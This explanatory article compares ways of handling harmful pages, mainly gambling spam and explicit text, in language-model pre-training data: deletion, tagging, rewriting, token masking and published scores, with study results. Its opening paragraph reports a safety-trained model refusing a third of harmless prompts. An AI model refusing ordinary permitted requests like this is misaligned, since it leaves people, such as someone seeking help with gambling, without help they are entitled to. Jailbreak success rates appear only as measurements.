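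Some of the safety may come from refusing too often. Minder and colleagues found that the finished model, SafeLM, refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 14% to 17% for their own small models. When they gave SafeLM their own post-training, its refusal rate fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem on a different set of 300 harmless prompts. A chatbot that refuses too readily could turn away someone who wants help to stop gambling.

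### When to begin

A developer can also change the text partway through pre-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags to the mixture at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe pages.

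| Test | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, which chooses each token from the ten most probable, the model that saw only safe pages was the least safe straight after pre-training, which supports the earlier finding about deletion. That model also answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the extra material from the start. Deletion might remove some factual knowledge, but Maini and colleagues found almost no difference on the same trivia test (34.6% for safe pages only and 35.2% for unfiltered text).

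A later start also means less of the new material, so the study can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues argue that timing itself must matter, since more material didn't consistently make the models safer, but a medium amount could be best whenever it is introduced. A fairer test would give every model the same amount at different times. The extra runs would be expensive, since each run took 32 H100 chips for six or seven days, or roughly 5,000 GPU-hours.

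Starting at the beginning is better for a developer who plans to use Safe Beam Search. Without Safe Beam Search, a delay of about 20% looks reasonable, though another corpus might give a different figure.

### Hiding only the offending words

Deleting a whole page wastes usable text when only a few words are the problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that works on single tokens. They targeted medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, rather than gambling or obscenity. They wanted models to learn little medicine but still learn related subjects such as biology.

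They compared two ways to hide a token. Masking leaves it on the page but gives the model no training signal for predicting it:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 0 if token xₜ is medical and 1 otherwise. The model still receives medical tokens as context for later tokens. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original.

Labelling millions of tokens by hand is impractical, so Rathi and Radford used the internal features of an existing language model, Gemma 2 9B. They picked 600 features that respond to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of these labelled tokens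 and ran it over the corpus. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages.

For the same loss of medical ability, hiding tokens harmed the prediction of biology text less than deleting pages did. In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, hiding tokens also removed medical ability far more thoroughly. A model trained on unfiltered text could match the medical ability of the token-filtered model with about a 7,000th of the computing, compared with a 30th for the page-filtered model. The two methods did about equally well on multiple-choice tests of other subjects, so hiding tokens preserved only slightly more of the wanted abilities.

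Token removal also made refusals easier to teach. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on page-filtered text refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a model can easily separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. They don't expect this to hold for toxicity, because toxic text mostly uses words that also occur elsewhere. Gambling probably falls between medicine and toxicity, because casino names are rare outside gambling pages but phrases like "claim your bonus" are ordinary English.

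When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold to hide more tokens made up for a poor classifier, but it also hurt the model's other abilities and worked best with larger models. Rough labels were less of a problem, since a classifier trained by giving every token its page's label was only slightly worse as a filter. This is encouraging for filtering gambling content, where page labels are much easier to get than token labels.

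*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes a similar method, SLUNG, which adjusts the training signal token by token so that a model can read risky text without learning to write it. The paper does not test SLUNG in pre-training from scratch.

### Publishing the score

The simplest alternative is to leave the page alone and store its score beside it, much as GlotCC marked adult pages. Each user then sets a threshold. At one byte per page, scores for the October 2026 crawl would take about 2 gigabytes, which is little compared with terabytes of text. But a careless user may ignore the scores and train on everything.

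Maini and colleagues also propose a report card for each corpus that shows how its pages are graded and how often certain harmful phrases occur. Their list includes "illegal gambling" but no casino slogans, so a corpus full of betting spam could get a good report.

### When the classifier is wrong

These choices matter most for pages that the classifier gets wrong, and there may be many of them. Minder and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to check 975 pages that Maini and colleagues' released classifier gave the worst grade. Claude confirmed that grade for only 2.7% of the pages and judged 61% benign. The false alarms included source code, safety data sheets and search-engine spam.

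| Option | Effect on a harmless page flagged by mistake | Extra work after scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The model never sees it | Almost none |
| Tag | The model learns it, but may avoid writing anything similar | Slower text generation, if the developer uses Safe Beam Search |
| Rewrite | The model learns a version that may lack details | A language model rewrites every flagged page |
| Hide words | The model loses some words and keeps the rest | A classifier has to score every token |
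| Publish the score | Any user can restore it | Storage |

If a classifier flags helpline pages, tagging them could do more harm than deleting them. Safe Beam Search may steer the model away from the tagged pages' advice just when a user needs it. If the pages were deleted, the model could still learn some of that advice from other pages.

Deleting, marking and rewriting are all ineffective when the classifier misses a casino page, because the model then trains on it as ordinary text. Publishing each page's score at least lets later users look for missed pages just below the threshold.

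### Four pages, four answers

If the law forbids a developer from holding certain material, such as sexual images or text involving children, the developer has to delete it, because tagged or masked material stays in the corpus. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a model for businesses, describes removing known domains for child sexual exploitation and for sexual content before using a classifier to find more. China's sampling tests count bad items in the training data, so tagged pornography would presumably still count against the developer. Publishing classifier scores with the corpus doesn't remove a legal duty either, since whoever distributes the corpus also distributes the pages.

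Deletion is still the best choice for a lawful spam page that contains only casino offers. There is no useful text to save, and rewriting a thousand copies would just repeat the same warning. A developer who wants the model to recognise such spam can keep a small, varied sample and tag or rewrite it.

When a news page contains injected casino links, the developer should cut out the links and keep the article, which makes sense without them. If the classifier misjudges where the links end, the training data loses a sentence or two of news. Deleting the page would lose the whole article, and tagging it would teach the model to associate the article's subject, such as local politics, with harmful text.

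Masking is the most attractive option for a novel with one explicit scene. The scene stays in the model's input, so later pages still make sense, but the model isn't trained to generate it. Replacing the scene with a conversation between a parent and child would spoil the book. A developer who wants a model for adult fiction could leave the novel whole and rely on a published score, while one building a talking toy might as well delete the novel.

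A guide to gambling addiction should stay unchanged. Masking words such as "casino" and "bonus" would remove words the language model needs to explain how gambling offers work, and a rewrite might drop the helpline's number. If the classifier keeps flagging such guides, its training set needs more of them as hard negatives.
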